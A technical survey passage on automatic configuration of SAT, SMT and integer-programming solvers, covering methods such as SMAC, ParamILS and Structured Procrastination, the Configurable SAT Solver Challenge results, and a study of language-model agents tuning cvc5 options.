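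In slides for a talk with the same title, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2011) reported that SMAC was significantly better than FocusedILS on 11 of the 17 tasks and better than GGA on 13, and never significantly worse than either. The configurations it found were between 0.93 and 2.25 times as fast as those from FocusedILS, and between 1.01 and 2.76 times as fast as those from GGA. Many of the wins were small. For SPEAR on one software verification instance, for example, the median result was 0.604 seconds with SMAC and 0.611 with FocusedILS. SMAC and ROAR were also more reliable, since on many tasks a few of the 25 searches with FocusedILS or GGA ended with very poor configurations.

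The table shows the six tasks with sets of instances. The figures are mean runtimes in seconds on test instances, and each is the median over 25 searches. FocusedILS can only search a short list of values for each parameter, so the last two columns compare it with SMAC on the same lists.

| Task | Default | ROAR | SMAC | GGA | SMAC, short lists | FocusedILS, short lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
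| SAPS, grid completion | 1.18 | 0.752 | 0.705 | 0.784 | 0.765 | 0.762 |
| SAPS, graph colouring | 2.50 | 0.180 | 0.177 | 0.282 | 0.294 | 0.291 |
| SPEAR, grid completion | 0.327 | 0.184 | 0.165 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| SPEAR, graph colouring | 1.62 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| CPLEX, auctions | 0.740 | 0.667 | 0.345 | 0.437 | 0.350 | 0.323 |
| CPLEX, knapsack problems | 4.87 | 2.81 | 1.20 | 3.42 | 1.24 | 2.71 |

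When SMAC and FocusedILS chose from the same lists of parameter values, their results were within 9% of each other on five of the six tasks. SMAC had a large lead only on the knapsack problems. Its big advantage in tuning SAPS for graph colouring came from using values between those on the lists, and ROAR found equally good values without a model.

On the four SAT tasks, ROAR's results were within 12% of SMAC's, so the racing and the freedom to use any value account for most of the gain. The model mattered much more for CPLEX, where ROAR achieved less than a fifth of SMAC's time saving on the auctions and just over half on the knapsack problems. Hutter and colleagues attribute this to good configurations being rare in such a large space. FocusedILS found them without a model, though, and did slightly better than SMAC on the auctions.

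A later comparison was more favourable to models. *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) reports 11 tuning tasks on which SMAC's forest and a neural network both beat random search, almost always significantly. Random search still found configurations much better than the defaults.

### Capping and later versions

The first version of SMAC had no capping, so with a long cutoff time it could waste nearly its whole time budget on slow runs. In one two-day search on CPLEX with a cutoff of 10,000 seconds, SMAC made only 49 runs. Fifteen of them timed out and three more took over 5,000 seconds each, although capping could safely have stopped all 18 within 100 seconds. SMAC's results on that task were three times worse than ParamILS's, but they were 1.28 times better on the same instances with a cutoff of 300 seconds.

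Capping was harder to add to SMAC than to ParamILS because SMAC fits a model to the runtimes. A run that SMAC stops after 20 seconds shows only that the true runtime is more than 20 seconds. Recording the runtime as 20 seconds makes bad configurations look better than they are, and ignoring the run discards evidence that they are bad. *Bayesian Optimization With Censored Response Data* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2013) solved this by filling in the missing runtimes. SMAC first fits the forest to the completed runs. For each stopped run, it then draws plausible runtimes from the forest's prediction, restricted to values above the point where the run stopped. It refits the forest with these values and repeats the process. Drawing several values instead of using one best guess keeps the model from becoming overconfident about the stopped runs.

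A comparison of SMAC with and without capping used five sets of instances for CPLEX and two for SPEAR, with a cutoff of 10,000 seconds and two days per search. Capping improved the results on all seven sets, significantly on four. On software verification problems, the median result for SPEAR was 126 times better with capping than without. This difference is far larger than any between rival configurators in the 2011 tests.

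Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, used the version of SMAC with capping on 16 combinations of solver and instance set. PAR-10 improved by factors ranging from 1.02, for the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat on hardware verification, to 857, for the SAT solver SATenstein on random formulas. On those formulas, SATenstein's default configuration had a PAR-10 of 6,000 seconds with a cutoff of 600 seconds, so it failed on practically every instance.

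*SMAC3* (2021) describes a later Python package, which people also use to tune machine learning models. Its solver preset keeps most of the original design, including the default configuration as the starting point, the random forest, expected improvement on logarithms and aggressive racing. SMAC has tuned SAT solvers with more than 300 parameters, and 2026 studies of integer programming still use it as a baseline.

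Users often care about more than one measure, such as runtime and solution quality. *MO-SMAC* (Rook, Benjamins and colleagues, 2025) extends SMAC to search for a set of configurations that represent different compromises. Suppose one configuration takes 20 seconds and gets within 5% of the optimum, while another takes 60 seconds and gets within 1%. Neither is better on both measures, so MO-SMAC keeps both. It would discard a third that takes 70 seconds and gets within 5%. MO-SMAC replaces expected improvement with the predicted gain in *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that the set matches or beats, up to a fixed reference point. It beat the baseline methods in tests from four areas of AI. It was competitive with a multi-objective version of ParamILS on individual tasks and performed best overall.

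### GGA and irace

GGA, which Ansótegui, Sellmann and Tierney published in 2009, keeps a population of configurations and improves it over many generations. It divides the population into two groups, called genders, and runs only one of them. Members of that group compete on a sample of training instances, and the fastest produce offspring with members of the other group. The offspring combine their parents' parameter values, with occasional random changes. Later generations compete on more instances. In the 2011 comparison, the population was 70, and the number of runs per configuration rose from 5 in the first generation to 70 in the hundredth. A 2015 version adds a random forest that predicts which offspring will do well.

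irace builds on F-Race, a racing method from 2002. In each round it draws a set of configurations and runs them all on one instance after another. After the first few instances it begins to apply a statistical test, and it drops any configuration that is significantly worse than the best. It then draws the next round's configurations from probability distributions centred on the survivors, and these distributions get narrower from round to round. irace needs statistical evidence before it rejects a configuration, whereas SMAC often needs just one bad run. irace is therefore less likely to lose a good configuration by bad luck, but it spends more runs on poor ones.

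### Configurators with guarantees

None of these methods comes with a useful limit on how long it takes to find a good configuration. In 2017, Kleinberg and colleagues presented Structured Procrastination, the first general configurator with such a limit for mean runtime. Kleinberg, Lucier and colleagues (2019), in *Procrastinating with Confidence*, define what it guarantees. Let OPT be the mean runtime of the best configuration. A configuration is *(ε, δ)-optimal* if there is a time limit t such that

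- its mean runtime is at most (1 + ε) · OPT when every run stops at t, and
- at most a fraction δ of its runs would take longer than t.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and OPT = 10 seconds, the mean runtime is at most 11 seconds when runs are cut off at the time limit, and no more than 5% of runs reach that limit. The definition allows this fraction to be cut off because a few extremely long runs can dominate the true mean, and a configurator might never observe them. Structured Procrastination returns an (ε, δ)-optimal configuration with high probability for any solver and set of instances.

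In the worst case, ruling out a single configuration takes time of the order of

OPT / (ε² · δ).

In the example this is 10 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, before constant factors. Halving ε quadruples the time. A solver like SPEAR has too many configurations to test them all this way, so for large spaces these methods test a random sample. A sample of 459 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of the best 1% of configurations, and testing all 459 at this rate would take about 106 days of processor time. Good configurations are rare for a solver like CPLEX, so even the best 1% may include many mediocre ones.

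Structured Procrastination is named for how it postpones long runs. It starts each run with a short time limit. If the run doesn't finish, it goes to the back of a queue and its limit doubles. According to *LeapsAndBounds* (2018), the worst-case runtimes of SMAC, ParamILS, GGA and irace can be longer than Structured Procrastination's by an arbitrarily large factor. On ordinary tasks, however, Structured Procrastination is often impractically slow, because it precisely estimates the runtime of every configuration, even obviously bad ones.

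Its successors keep a worst-case guarantee but need less time on easier tasks. LeapsAndBounds uses fewer runs on configurations whose runtimes vary little, and it finished much faster than Structured Procrastination when tuning the SAT solver minisat. Its refinement, CapsAndRuns, also rejects slow configurations early. Both methods require the user to fix ε and δ in advance, without knowing how long the search will take. The 2019 method of Kleinberg and colleagues removes this requirement. It always continues with the configuration that could still have the lowest runtime, given the evidence so far, and its guarantee tightens the longer it runs.

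*Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) replaces mean runtime with a utility function, which measures how much an answer is worth to the user after a given time. If an answer is worth almost nothing after an hour, a two-hour run and a two-year run have almost the same utility. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method finds a configuration whose average utility is within ε of the best, where δ is now the allowed chance of error.

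### Which parameters matter

SMAC's forest can also show which parameters affect the runtime most. *Functional ANOVA*, the method in the 2014 paper by Hutter and colleagues, divides the variance of the predicted runtimes among single parameters and combinations of them. Suppose a solver has two on/off parameters, a and b. It takes 10 seconds whenever a is off, 2 seconds with only a on, and 6 seconds with both on. The mean is 7 seconds and the variance 11. Averaged over both values of b, the runtime is 10 seconds with a off and 4 with a on, which is 3 above and 3 below the mean. Parameter a alone accounts for a variance of 3² = 9, or 82% of the total. The same calculation gives 1 for b, and the remaining 1 comes from the interaction between a and b. With a random forest, the calculation is exact and fast even for dozens of parameters.

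For the 16 combinations of solver and instance set, the effects of single parameters together explained 20% to 88% of the variance. The most extreme case was SPEAR on hardware verification, where one parameter, the rule for choosing the next variable, explained 87%. On software verification problems, the best rule was to take variables in the order they were created. This surprised SPEAR's developer, who realised from it that translating these problems into SAT creates the important variables first.

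Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Identifying Key Algorithm Parameters and Instance Features Using Forward Selection* (2013), reached a similar result with a different method. They ran 1,000 random configurations of each solver on sets of instances, then added parameters one at a time to a model that predicts performance. A model with two parameters often predicted performance about as well as one with all of them. On some instances, setting those two well and the rest at random made the solver orders of magnitude faster than setting every parameter at random. In many cases, however, the best values for the two parameters were the defaults.

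Much of the variance comes from bad settings that the developers had already avoided. The 2014 paper also measures what explains improvements over the default, by treating every configuration worse than the default as equal to it. Single parameters then explain between 5% and 74% of the variance, and the median over the 16 cases falls from about 46% to 26%. For CPLEX on lot-sizing problems, a type of production planning, the share falls from 55% to 5%, but for SPEAR on software verification it barely changes, from 76% to 74%.

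Hutter and colleagues also used SMAC to tune only the ten most important of CPLEX's 76 parameters. It found good configurations, often faster than when it tuned all 76, but given more time, tuning the other 66 as well brought further gains. They had picked the ten using earlier searches over all 76, so restricting the search did not save time overall. Functional ANOVA describes the whole space of configurations, whereas ablation analysis traces the gain along a path from the default to one tuned configuration.

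## What configuration adds to SAT solvers

Tuning with ParamILS made the SAT solver SPEAR more than 500 times faster on software verification problems but only 4.5 times faster on hardware verification problems (Hutter, Babić and colleagues, 2007, *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures*).

### Why SPEAR gained more on software than on hardware

The software set contained 604 formulas from CALYSTO, a tool that checks programs for bugs. The hardware set contained 754 formulas from IBM, used to check whether a circuit can go wrong within a fixed number of steps. The researchers used half of each set for training and half for testing. They ran ten copies of FocusedILS in parallel, for three days on software and two on hardware. The table shows mean runtimes in seconds on the test instances that SPEAR's default could solve. It includes MiniSat 2.0, a leading solver of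 the time.

| Solver | Software verification | Hardware verification |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSat 2.0 | 30 | 298 |
| SPEAR, default | 787 | 341 |
| SPEAR, tuned for the family | 1.35 | 75 |

SPEAR's default was nearly as fast as MiniSat on hardware instances but 26 times slower than MiniSat on software instances. Much of the 500-fold gain therefore made up for a poor default. The tuned SPEAR was about 4 times faster than MiniSat on the hardware instances and 22 times faster on the software instances. The software figure rises to more than 100 times if the average includes four harder instances that SPEAR's default failed to solve.

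SPEAR's default settings performed poorly on software instances because its developer, Domagoj Babić, had tuned them on a few medium-sized hardware instances and some small software ones. He avoided large software instances because they could take too long to solve, and the resulting settings worked badly on them.

The software formulas also had more in common for a configurator to exploit. One tool generated them all from five programs to check for null pointers. The configuration tuned for them always tries "false" first, which corresponds to trying null values first. It also restarts after only 50 conflicts and makes no random choices. The best configuration for hardware restarts less often and makes about 5% of its early choices at random. The default failed on 90 of the 377 hardware test instances, and the tuned version solved only four more.

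### The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge

The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC) tested whether other solvers gain as much. Its organisers ran it in 2013 and 2014 alongside the main SAT competition. Developers submitted their solvers with a list of parameters and allowed values, and the organisers tuned every solver separately for each instance family:

1. They ran each configurator for two days, on five processor cores in 2013 and four in 2014, with a cutoff time of 300 seconds per solver run.
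2. They tested the resulting configurations on all the training instances and kept the best one.
3. They ran that configuration on unseen test instances. In each track, the solver with the fewest timeouts won, and mean runtime decided ties.

The conference slides by Hutter, Balint and colleagues (2013), *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge 2013*, list ParamILS, SMAC and GGA as the configurators and give an overall budget of roughly 5,000 processor days. The later journal article by Hutter and colleagues gives a lower figure of 2,250 processor days for tuning in 2013. The organisers used only ParamILS and SMAC that year because GGA needed several cores at once and its jobs waited in the cluster's queue for months. In 2014 they ran all three configurators, except GGA on a few solvers it could not handle, and tuning took 2,880 processor days. The slides and the article agree on the number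 of timeouts for every solver.

The next table shows selected 2014 results from *Results of the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge 2014*, a technical report by Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues. Timeouts count as 300 seconds in the mean runtimes.

| Solver | Instance family | Test instances | Timeouts, default → tuned | Mean runtime in seconds, default → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbSAT | Random formulas, five alternatives per clause | 250 | 250 → 0 | 300 → 2.0 |
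| Clasp | N-Rooks (too many rooks or queens on a board) | 351 | 81 → 0 | 81.8 → 4.7 |
| Clasp | Graph isomorphism (do two networks have the same structure?) | 351 | 43 → 9 | 39.7 → 20.3 |
| Lingeling | Circuit Fuzz (randomly generated circuits) | 302 | 30 → 18 | 47.8 → 32.0 |
| Clasp | Hardware model checking | 302 | 44 → 30 | 57.8 → 47.3 |
| Lingeling | Hardware model checking | 302 | 20 → 20 | 43.7 → 42.6 |
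| Lingeling | IBM hardware verification | 302 | 69 → 69 | 80.4 → 77.2 |
| Minisat-HACK | Graph isomorphism | 351 | 50 → 50 | 45.1 → 44.5 |
| Clasp | LABS (sequences unlike shifted copies of themselves) | 351 | 87 → 93 | 85.3 → 88.5 |
| CSCCSat2014 | Random formulas, seven alternatives per clause | 250 | 3 → 6 | 17.7 → 20.1 |

The technical report covers 72 combinations of solver and instance family. According to a count from its tables, tuning reduced the number of test timeouts in 37 of them, left it unchanged in 30 and increased it in 5. In 8 of the 30 unchanged cases, the default configuration already solved every instance, and in 7 the solver solved none before or after tuning.

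Tuning improved ProbSAT's PAR-10 score on random formulas by a factor of 1,500, the largest improvement in the challenge. ProbSAT's default configuration solved none of the formulas, so the factor depends heavily on the penalty for timeouts. If a timeout counts as 300 seconds, the factor is about 150. The best default configuration, YalSAT's, solved all the same formulas in 4.9 seconds on average, and the tuned ProbSAT was only about 2.5 times faster.

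### How tuning changed the ranking

The solver with the best default did not win any of the seven tracks. The next table compares the lowest number of timeouts among the solvers with default settings and after tuning.

| Track | Test instances | Best default | Best after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 industrial | 1,208 | Riss3g, 122 | Lingeling, 115 |
| 2013 crafted | 702 | Forl-nodrup, 135 | Clasp, 96 |
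| 2013 random | 750 | Simpsat, 254 | Clasp, 250 |
| 2014 industrial | 906 | Minisat-HACK, 113 | Lingeling, 107 |
| 2014 crafted | 1,053 | Lingeling, 115 | Clasp, 102 |
| 2014 random | 750 | DCCASat+march-rw, 2 | Clasp, 0 |
| 2014 random, satisfiable only | 750 | CSCCSat2014, 5 | ProbSAT, 4 |

Clasp rose the most in the 2014 rankings after tuning. On crafted problems, tuning moved it from fifth of six solvers to first and cut its timeouts from 211 to 102.

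Some changes in rank involved very few instances. The organisers wrote on the CSSC website that none of the top three solvers in 2013 would have placed there with their defaults. According to the results in the journal article, this holds only for the random track. In that track, the six best solvers timed out on 254 to 261 instances with their defaults, including 250 from a family that none of them could solve, so the ranking depended on at most 11 instances.

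Tuning improved individual solvers much more than it improved the best available result. In the 2014 industrial track, tuning let Clasp solve 20 more instances, but the best tuned solver solved only six more than the best default. The main exception is the 2013 crafted track, where that difference was 39 instances out of 702. These differences are calculated from the published totals, and the organisers do not report them. They suggest that tuning often helps a solver catch up with solvers whose defaults already suit the instance family. Counting solved instances also misses speedups on easier problems. In 2013, Lingeling solved every software verification instance with its default settings, and tuning still made it 20 times faster.

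The 2013 challenge also included Riss3gExt, an experimental extension of Riss3g to which the developer had added many new techniques in a week. With default settings, the two versions performed almost equally, with 123 and 122 timeouts in the industrial track and 148 each in the crafted track. After tuning, Riss3gExt had 82 industrial and 44 crafted timeouts, while Riss3g had 117 and 131. This larger gain therefore required both the new techniques and tuning. Riss3gExt could not win medals because its code was not public. Its developer later found a bug that made it call some satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable, though the organisers saw no wrong answers on test instances whose status they knew.

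### When tuning fails

After the 2014 challenge, Hutter and colleagues investigated why Clasp improved so much on N-Rooks and got worse on LABS. They ran 100 random configurations on both families. About 20 beat the default on N-Rooks, but none did on LABS, where the default was already very good.

Runs on N-Rooks were also faster, so the configurators completed about 14,400 of them in two days, compared with 1,800 on LABS. Overtuning was also a problem. Among the best 20% of the random configurations, the rank correlation between training and test performance was 0.98 on N-Rooks but only 0.49 on LABS. The researchers later ran 32 copies of SMAC for ten days each, which reduced Clasp's timeouts on the LABS training instances from 86 to 83 but increased them on the test instances from 87 to 88.

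More parameters did not guarantee a larger gain. DCCASat+march-rw combines two solvers and has a single parameter, which divides the time between them. Tuning that parameter made it at least four times faster on all three of its instance families. Clasp has 75 parameters and took longer to tune. On one family of random formulas, SMAC needed at least 10,000 seconds (almost three hours) to find anything better than Clasp's default. If the tuning budget had been much smaller, DCCASat+march-rw would have won that track.

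The organisers also checked whether a cutoff of 300 seconds had favoured configurations that are good only on easy instances. They reran the tuned solvers from the 2014 industrial track with a cutoff of 5,000 seconds, as in the main SAT competition. Every solver still had fewer timeouts than with its default settings, but the gains were smaller. Lingeling's timeouts fell from 82 to 78, and Clasp's from 104 to 90. With this cutoff, the six solvers finished in the same order before and after tuning, though this was partly chance because there were two ties on timeouts.

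### Uniform families and mixed competition sets

The CSSC was designed to measure how much a user with one kind of problem can gain from configuration. The organisers chose families whose instances had a common origin and avoided those that were too easy or too hard. Each solver was configured separately for each family, so a configuration for N-Rooks could perform very badly on hardware verification without losing any points. In the main SAT competition, each solver uses a single default configuration per track, so a change that helps on one family may hurt performance as much on another. Developers also do not know the instances in advance.

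Tuning may add little when a solver's defaults already suit the problems, as Lingeling illustrates. Its developer had set the defaults using hardware verification instances similar to those in the challenge. In 2014, two days of tuning by several configurators did not change its number of timeouts on either hardware family.

Hutter and colleagues tested configuration directly on a mixed set of instances when they tuned SPEAR for the 2007 SAT competition. They ran BasicILS for three days on 300 instances, most of them from earlier competitions. On 106 other instances from the same collection, the tuned configuration was 21% faster than the default, measured by the geometric mean of the runtime ratios, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. This measure gives every instance equal weight, whereas the 500-fold figure compares mean runtimes and so depends mostly on the slowest instances.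 Part of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from the choice of average. The 21% is still a better guide to how much tuning might contribute to competition results, though it describes only one solver and one search.

### Building a solver from parameters

If a solver's parameters offer enough choices between whole components, tuning it amounts to designing a new solver.

In *SATenstein*, KhudaBukhsh, Xu and colleagues (2016) took this approach with local search solvers such as SAPS. They combined components from 25 published solvers in one program with 42 parameters. One parameter selects among 13 published rules for choosing which variable to change. Others switch on clause weights like those in SAPS, or a list of recently changed variables that the solver may not change back. With a limited choice of values for each parameter, the program can become any of 2.01 × 10^14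 solvers. These include most of the leading local search solvers of the time and combinations that nobody had tried.

The researchers used FocusedILS to find a configuration for each of six instance families, with 20 searches of seven days per family. They also tuned the existing solvers in the same way, so the results show how much of the gain comes from tuning old designs and how much from combining their components. The table shows PAR-10 in seconds on test instances, with a cutoff of 600 seconds.

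| Instance family | Best existing solver, default | Best existing solver, tuned | SATenstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid completion | 25.42 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Graph colouring | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Random, three alternatives per clause | 1.77 | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| Random, from the HGEN2 generator | 33.28 | 31.77 | 0.02 |
| Factoring | 16.41 | 10.68 | 10.89 |
| Software verification | 385.12 | 16.45 | 4.75 |

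KhudaBukhsh and colleagues attribute SATenstein's success to its richer design space, because it beat the best tuned solver on five of the six families. However, dividing the figures in each row shows that tuning existing solvers contributed a larger factor than the new combination on every family except HGEN2. On software verification, for example, tuning improved the best result by a factor of 23, and the new combination improved it by a further 3.5. On HGEN2, tuning achieved almost nothing, while the new combination improved PAR-10 by a factor of about 1,600. Much of that improvement came from eliminating a few timeouts, and in median runtime SATenstein was about 75 times faster than the best tuned solver. The largest factor for tuning, 77 on grid completion, also came from eliminating timeouts, and the median runtime there stayed at 0.02 seconds.

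The developers of the 25 solvers invented most of the components in SATenstein. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues added others and had to make the components work together. For example, one step had two published rules, and they added nine more by borrowing from other solvers. FocusedILS then selected the combinations, and some of its selections differed from what was popular among developers. None of the six configurations used the "promising list", a technique found in many recent competition winners.

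*Captain Jack* (Tompkins, Balint and Hoos, 2011) presents a similar solver of the same name, which combines elements of two earlier ones, Sparrow and VE-Sampler. Its developers published nine configurations for different kinds of instances. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues tried all nine on each of their instance families and kept the best one for each. On software verification, Captain Jack slightly outperformed SATenstein, with a PAR-10 of 4.36 seconds. On graph colouring, none of the nine configurations was a good fit, and the solver solved only 0.3% of the instances.

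Holger Hoos, a co-developer of both solvers, calls the general approach *programming by optimization*. Developers look for design choices while they write a program, keep the promising alternatives as parameters instead of settling on one, and let a configurator choose among them for each use. SAT developers were moving in this direction at the time of the CSSC. Between 2013 and 2014, Lingeling went from 241 to 323 parameters and Riss from 125 to 214.

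Tuning can also lead developers to keep a technique they might otherwise remove. SPEAR's developer considered removing an unfinished technique for eliminating variables because it did not consistently help. He kept it after ParamILS found settings that made it effective. In such cases it is hard to say whether an improvement came from tuning or from a structural change, because a person wrote the component, but without the search it would have stayed switched off or been removed.

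### Language-model agents as configurators

SMT solvers extend SAT solvers with arithmetic and other theories, so that a formula can contain conditions such as x + y > 3. Tuning them dates back to at least 2007. According to UBC, SPEAR, which can also handle computer arithmetic, won a category of that year's SMT competition with settings from ParamILS. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (November 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported what they believe is the first use of general-purpose language-model agents to tune SMT solvers.

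The agents tuned cvc5, a widely used SMT solver with 494 options, for 13 divisions of the annual SMT competition. In the competition track they used, a solver must find values that satisfy the formula, and a separate program checks them. The final version of the procedure worked in rounds:

1. An agent reads the solver's documentation, its source code and the records of earlier rounds, and proposes changes to the options. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code take turns, and each starts without any memory of previous sessions.
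2. A fixed program runs the proposed configuration on all the training problems in a group of divisions, with a cutoff of 24 seconds, and checks the answers.
3. The program decides separately for each division. It normally keeps a change only if the solver gets more correct answers than the incumbent and gives no wrong ones.

The agents could change options but not the solver's code. Over about nine weeks they made 4,545 proposals, and the final configurations changed 78 options. There were 15,252 training problems by the end.

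On 2026 competition problems outside the training set, the tuned cvc5 solved 11,304 of 12,498, which is 3.3% more than the official version's 10,941. The geometric mean of the gains in the 13 divisions, which gives small divisions the same weight as large ones, was 7.8% for 2026 problems and 6.8% for 2025 problems. The table shows some of the 2026 results.

| Division | Test problems | Solved by official cvc5 | Solved by tuned cvc5 |
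|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | 919 | 481 | 640 |
| Equality with bit-vectors | 251 | 133 | 226 |
| Linear integer arithmetic | 1,004 | 754 | 826 |
| Floating point | 4,708 | 4,698 | 4,700 |
| Equality | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic | 729 | 556 | 504 |

The trade-off between families also appeared within a single division. In nonlinear integer arithmetic, configuration raised the number of solved problems from 189 to 420 in the ITS family but lowered it from 146 to 19 in the SAT14 family. SAT14 made up 17% of the division's test problems but only about 2% of its training problems, so losses in that family had little effect on the training performance that guided the search.

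Some of the gain came from adapting cvc5 to a shorter time limit. The solver tries several strategies in turn, and its official schedule is set for runs of 1,200 seconds. In nonlinear integer arithmetic, the first strategy can take 420 seconds, so with a 24-second cutoff the others may never start. Wang and colleagues tested this on 20 problems that the tuned version could solve. The solver solved one with the official schedule, eight when they configured it for a 24-second run, and 12 when they ran five strategies in parallel.

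Other gains probably came from avoiding a bug. When cvc5 runs its strategies as separate processes, it can apparently get stuck passing a long output from one process to another. The agents turned off separate processes for some kinds of problem. In one bit-vector category, 79 of the 94 problems that only the tuned version solved had very long outputs. The official version timed out at 1,200 seconds on all 79, while the tuned version took a median of 0.9 seconds. Fixing the bug could have achieved much the same gain.

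The comparison with official cvc5 is approximate because Wang and colleagues took its results from the competition's records instead of rerunning it on their own machines. Chance affected which changes the agents' search kept. In the last phase, the program accepted 57 changes, 46 of which initially added at most three solved problems each, while repeated runs of identical floating-point configurations differed by up to four problems. Only one of the 57 changes passed a significance test on its own, and none did after correction for the number of tests.

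The agents often explained why they expected a change to help, and 64% of the 964 hypotheses that Wang and colleagues extracted drew on earlier measurements. Measurements supported only 96 of the hypotheses and contradicted 113, and most of the others had inconclusive results or could not be evaluated. Wang and colleagues did not compare the agents with SMAC or ParamILS on the same task, so it is unclear whether agents that read the source code find better configurations than a conventional search with the same computing time.

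## Tuning integer programming solvers, and the vendors' own tools

The leading integer programming solvers are commercial and closed-source, so outside researchers can tune only the parameters that the vendors expose. The vendors of CPLEX, Gurobi, Xpress and COPT also supply their own tuning tools.

### The first configuration of CPLEX

In their 2009 paper on ParamILS, Hutter and colleagues reported what they believed were the first published results on automatically configuring CPLEX. They did not know the solver well and chose the parameters and values to search after one person-day with the user manual. They tuned version 10.1.1 for five instance families, using half of each for training and half for testing. For each family they ran FocusedILS ten times, with two days of processor time per search and a cutoff of 300 seconds per CPLEX run. They kept the configuration with the best training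 result.

The table shows results on the test instances, in seconds. The last column covers only the instances that both configurations solved within an hour.

| Instance family | Instances | PAR-10, default → tuned (300-second cutoff) | Mean runtime, default → tuned (one-hour cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions (which bids should the seller accept?) | 2,000 | 72 → 10.5 | 72 → 10.5 |
| Assigning jobs to machines | 343 | 5.37 → 2.35 | 5.37 → 2.39 |
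| Lot-sizing | 100 | 712 → 23.4 | 309 → 21.5 |
| Mixed-integer knapsack | 120 | 64.8 → 1.19 | 28 → 1.2 |
| Quadratic programs | 2,000 | 969 → 525 | 296 → 234 |

The penalty for timeouts inflates some of these gains. On the knapsack problems, PAR-10 improved by a factor of 54, but the mean runtime when each run was allowed an hour improved by a factor of 23. There were only 60 test instances, so a single timeout adds 50 seconds to PAR-10. The results of the ten searches also varied widely. On lot-sizing, their configurations had an average PAR-10 of 327 seconds, compared with 23.4 seconds for the one the researchers kept.

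The quadratic programs came from a project on the folding energies of RNA molecules. Tuning halved the timeouts on them at a limit of 300 seconds. With an hour per run, however, the tuned settings timed out on 21 of the 1,000 test instances, while the default timed out on none. ParamILS had stopped every run at 300 seconds and counted each unfinished one as 3,000 seconds, whether it needed 310 seconds or would never finish. The search therefore favoured settings that solved many instances within 300 seconds, even if they made others far slower.

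The published figures are enough to estimate PAR-10 with a one-hour cutoff. The tuned configuration averages 234 seconds on the 979 instances it solves, and each of the other 21 counts as 36,000 seconds, which gives about 985 seconds overall. The default scores at most 365 seconds, which assumes it needed the full hour for each of those 21. The tuned configuration was therefore more than twice as bad as the default at the one-hour cutoff, although it was nearly twice as good at the other cutoff.

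### CPLEX, Gurobi and lp_solve

In *Automated Configuration of Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2010), Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown repeated the experiment with newer software and two more solvers. They tuned 76 parameters of CPLEX 12.1, 25 of Gurobi 2.0.1 and 47 of lp_solve, an open-source solver. The search budget and cutoff were the same as before, but each test run could take up to 24 hours. The table gives mean runtimes in seconds for five of the seven instance families, again counting only test instances that both configurations solved.

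| Instance family | CPLEX, default → tuned | Gurobi, default → tuned | lp_solve, default → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer knapsack | 4.87 → 1.61 | 2.70 → 2.26 | no change |
| Auctions | 59.8 → 11.6 | 56.6 → 40.2 | 19,000 → 124 |
| Lot-sizing | 47.7 → 12.1 | 58.9 → 47.2 | 39,300 → 1,440 |
| Shift scheduling | 525 → 214 | 493 → 281 | no change |
| Wildlife corridors | 851 → 16.3 | 104 → 44.5 | 7,916 → 229 |

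Tuning made CPLEX 2 to 52 times faster and Gurobi 1.2 to 2.3 times faster, depending on the instance family. The largest speedup for lp_solve was 153-fold, on auctions, but the tuned version still took about twice as long there as CPLEX with default settings. On two families, ParamILS ran lp_solve thousands of times without solving a single training instance within 300 seconds, so it had nothing to compare and returned the default settings.

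On the wildlife corridor problems, which involve choosing land for grizzly bears to cross, Gurobi was about eight times faster than CPLEX with default settings, but CPLEX was almost three times faster once both were tuned. Much of CPLEX's 52-fold speedup therefore made up for defaults that suited these problems badly. Gurobi's smaller gains may mean that its defaults were better for these problem families, or that ParamILS had fewer ways to improve it, with 25 parameters to tune compared with CPLEX's 76.

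Some combinations of settings made Gurobi and lp_solve crash or return wrong answers. The researchers compared every result with a reference solution and gave wrong answers an infinite penalty. They also excluded the worst combinations from the search and sent bug reports to the developers. Without such checks, a configurator could select settings that make the solver finish quickly by returning wrong answers.

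In a second experiment, each solver had only ten seconds, and the aim was to minimize the *gap*, the relative difference between the best solution found and the best bound. ParamILS improved the result in 14 of 15 cases. On the wildlife corridor problems, the share of test instances for which CPLEX found no solution fell from 28% to 1%.

### ParamILS against CPLEX's own tool

CPLEX has included a tuning tool since version 11, released in November 2007. The vendor did not publish how the tool works, but Hutter and colleagues inferred from its output that it first ran the default configuration on every training instance. It then tried a short list of ready-made configurations, such as "easy" and "no cuts", and the list depended on the instances.

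The tool ran for up to two days on each of the seven families. It returned the default settings for three of them, in two cases because it ran out of time. On a set of small auctions, the settings it chose took 0.86 seconds, compared with 0.74 for the default. On the other three families, its settings made CPLEX 1.07 to 1.37 times faster.

With the same total computing time, ParamILS found a faster configuration than the tool on six of the seven families, by factors of 1.17 to 5.28. When each of its ten searches had two full days, the largest factor rose to 47. The exception among the seven was shift scheduling, where ParamILS had only 50 rather varied training instances. As the search went on, its configurations got better on those instances and worse on the test instances. After two days per search, its configuration took 479 seconds, against 426 for the tool's. (The 214 seconds in the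 table above apparently came from separate searches, which suggests that luck had a large effect.) Choosing from a short list of sensible configurations reduces the risk of overtuning but misses most of the possible gain.

### How Gurobi's tuner works

Gurobi discloses more about its tool. The steps below come from Gurobi's manual page *Parameter Tuning Tool* and from *Gurobi Performance on OET Benchmarks*, a talk by Miltenberger, the company's manager of optimisation support.

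1. The user sets one time limit for each run and another for the whole search.
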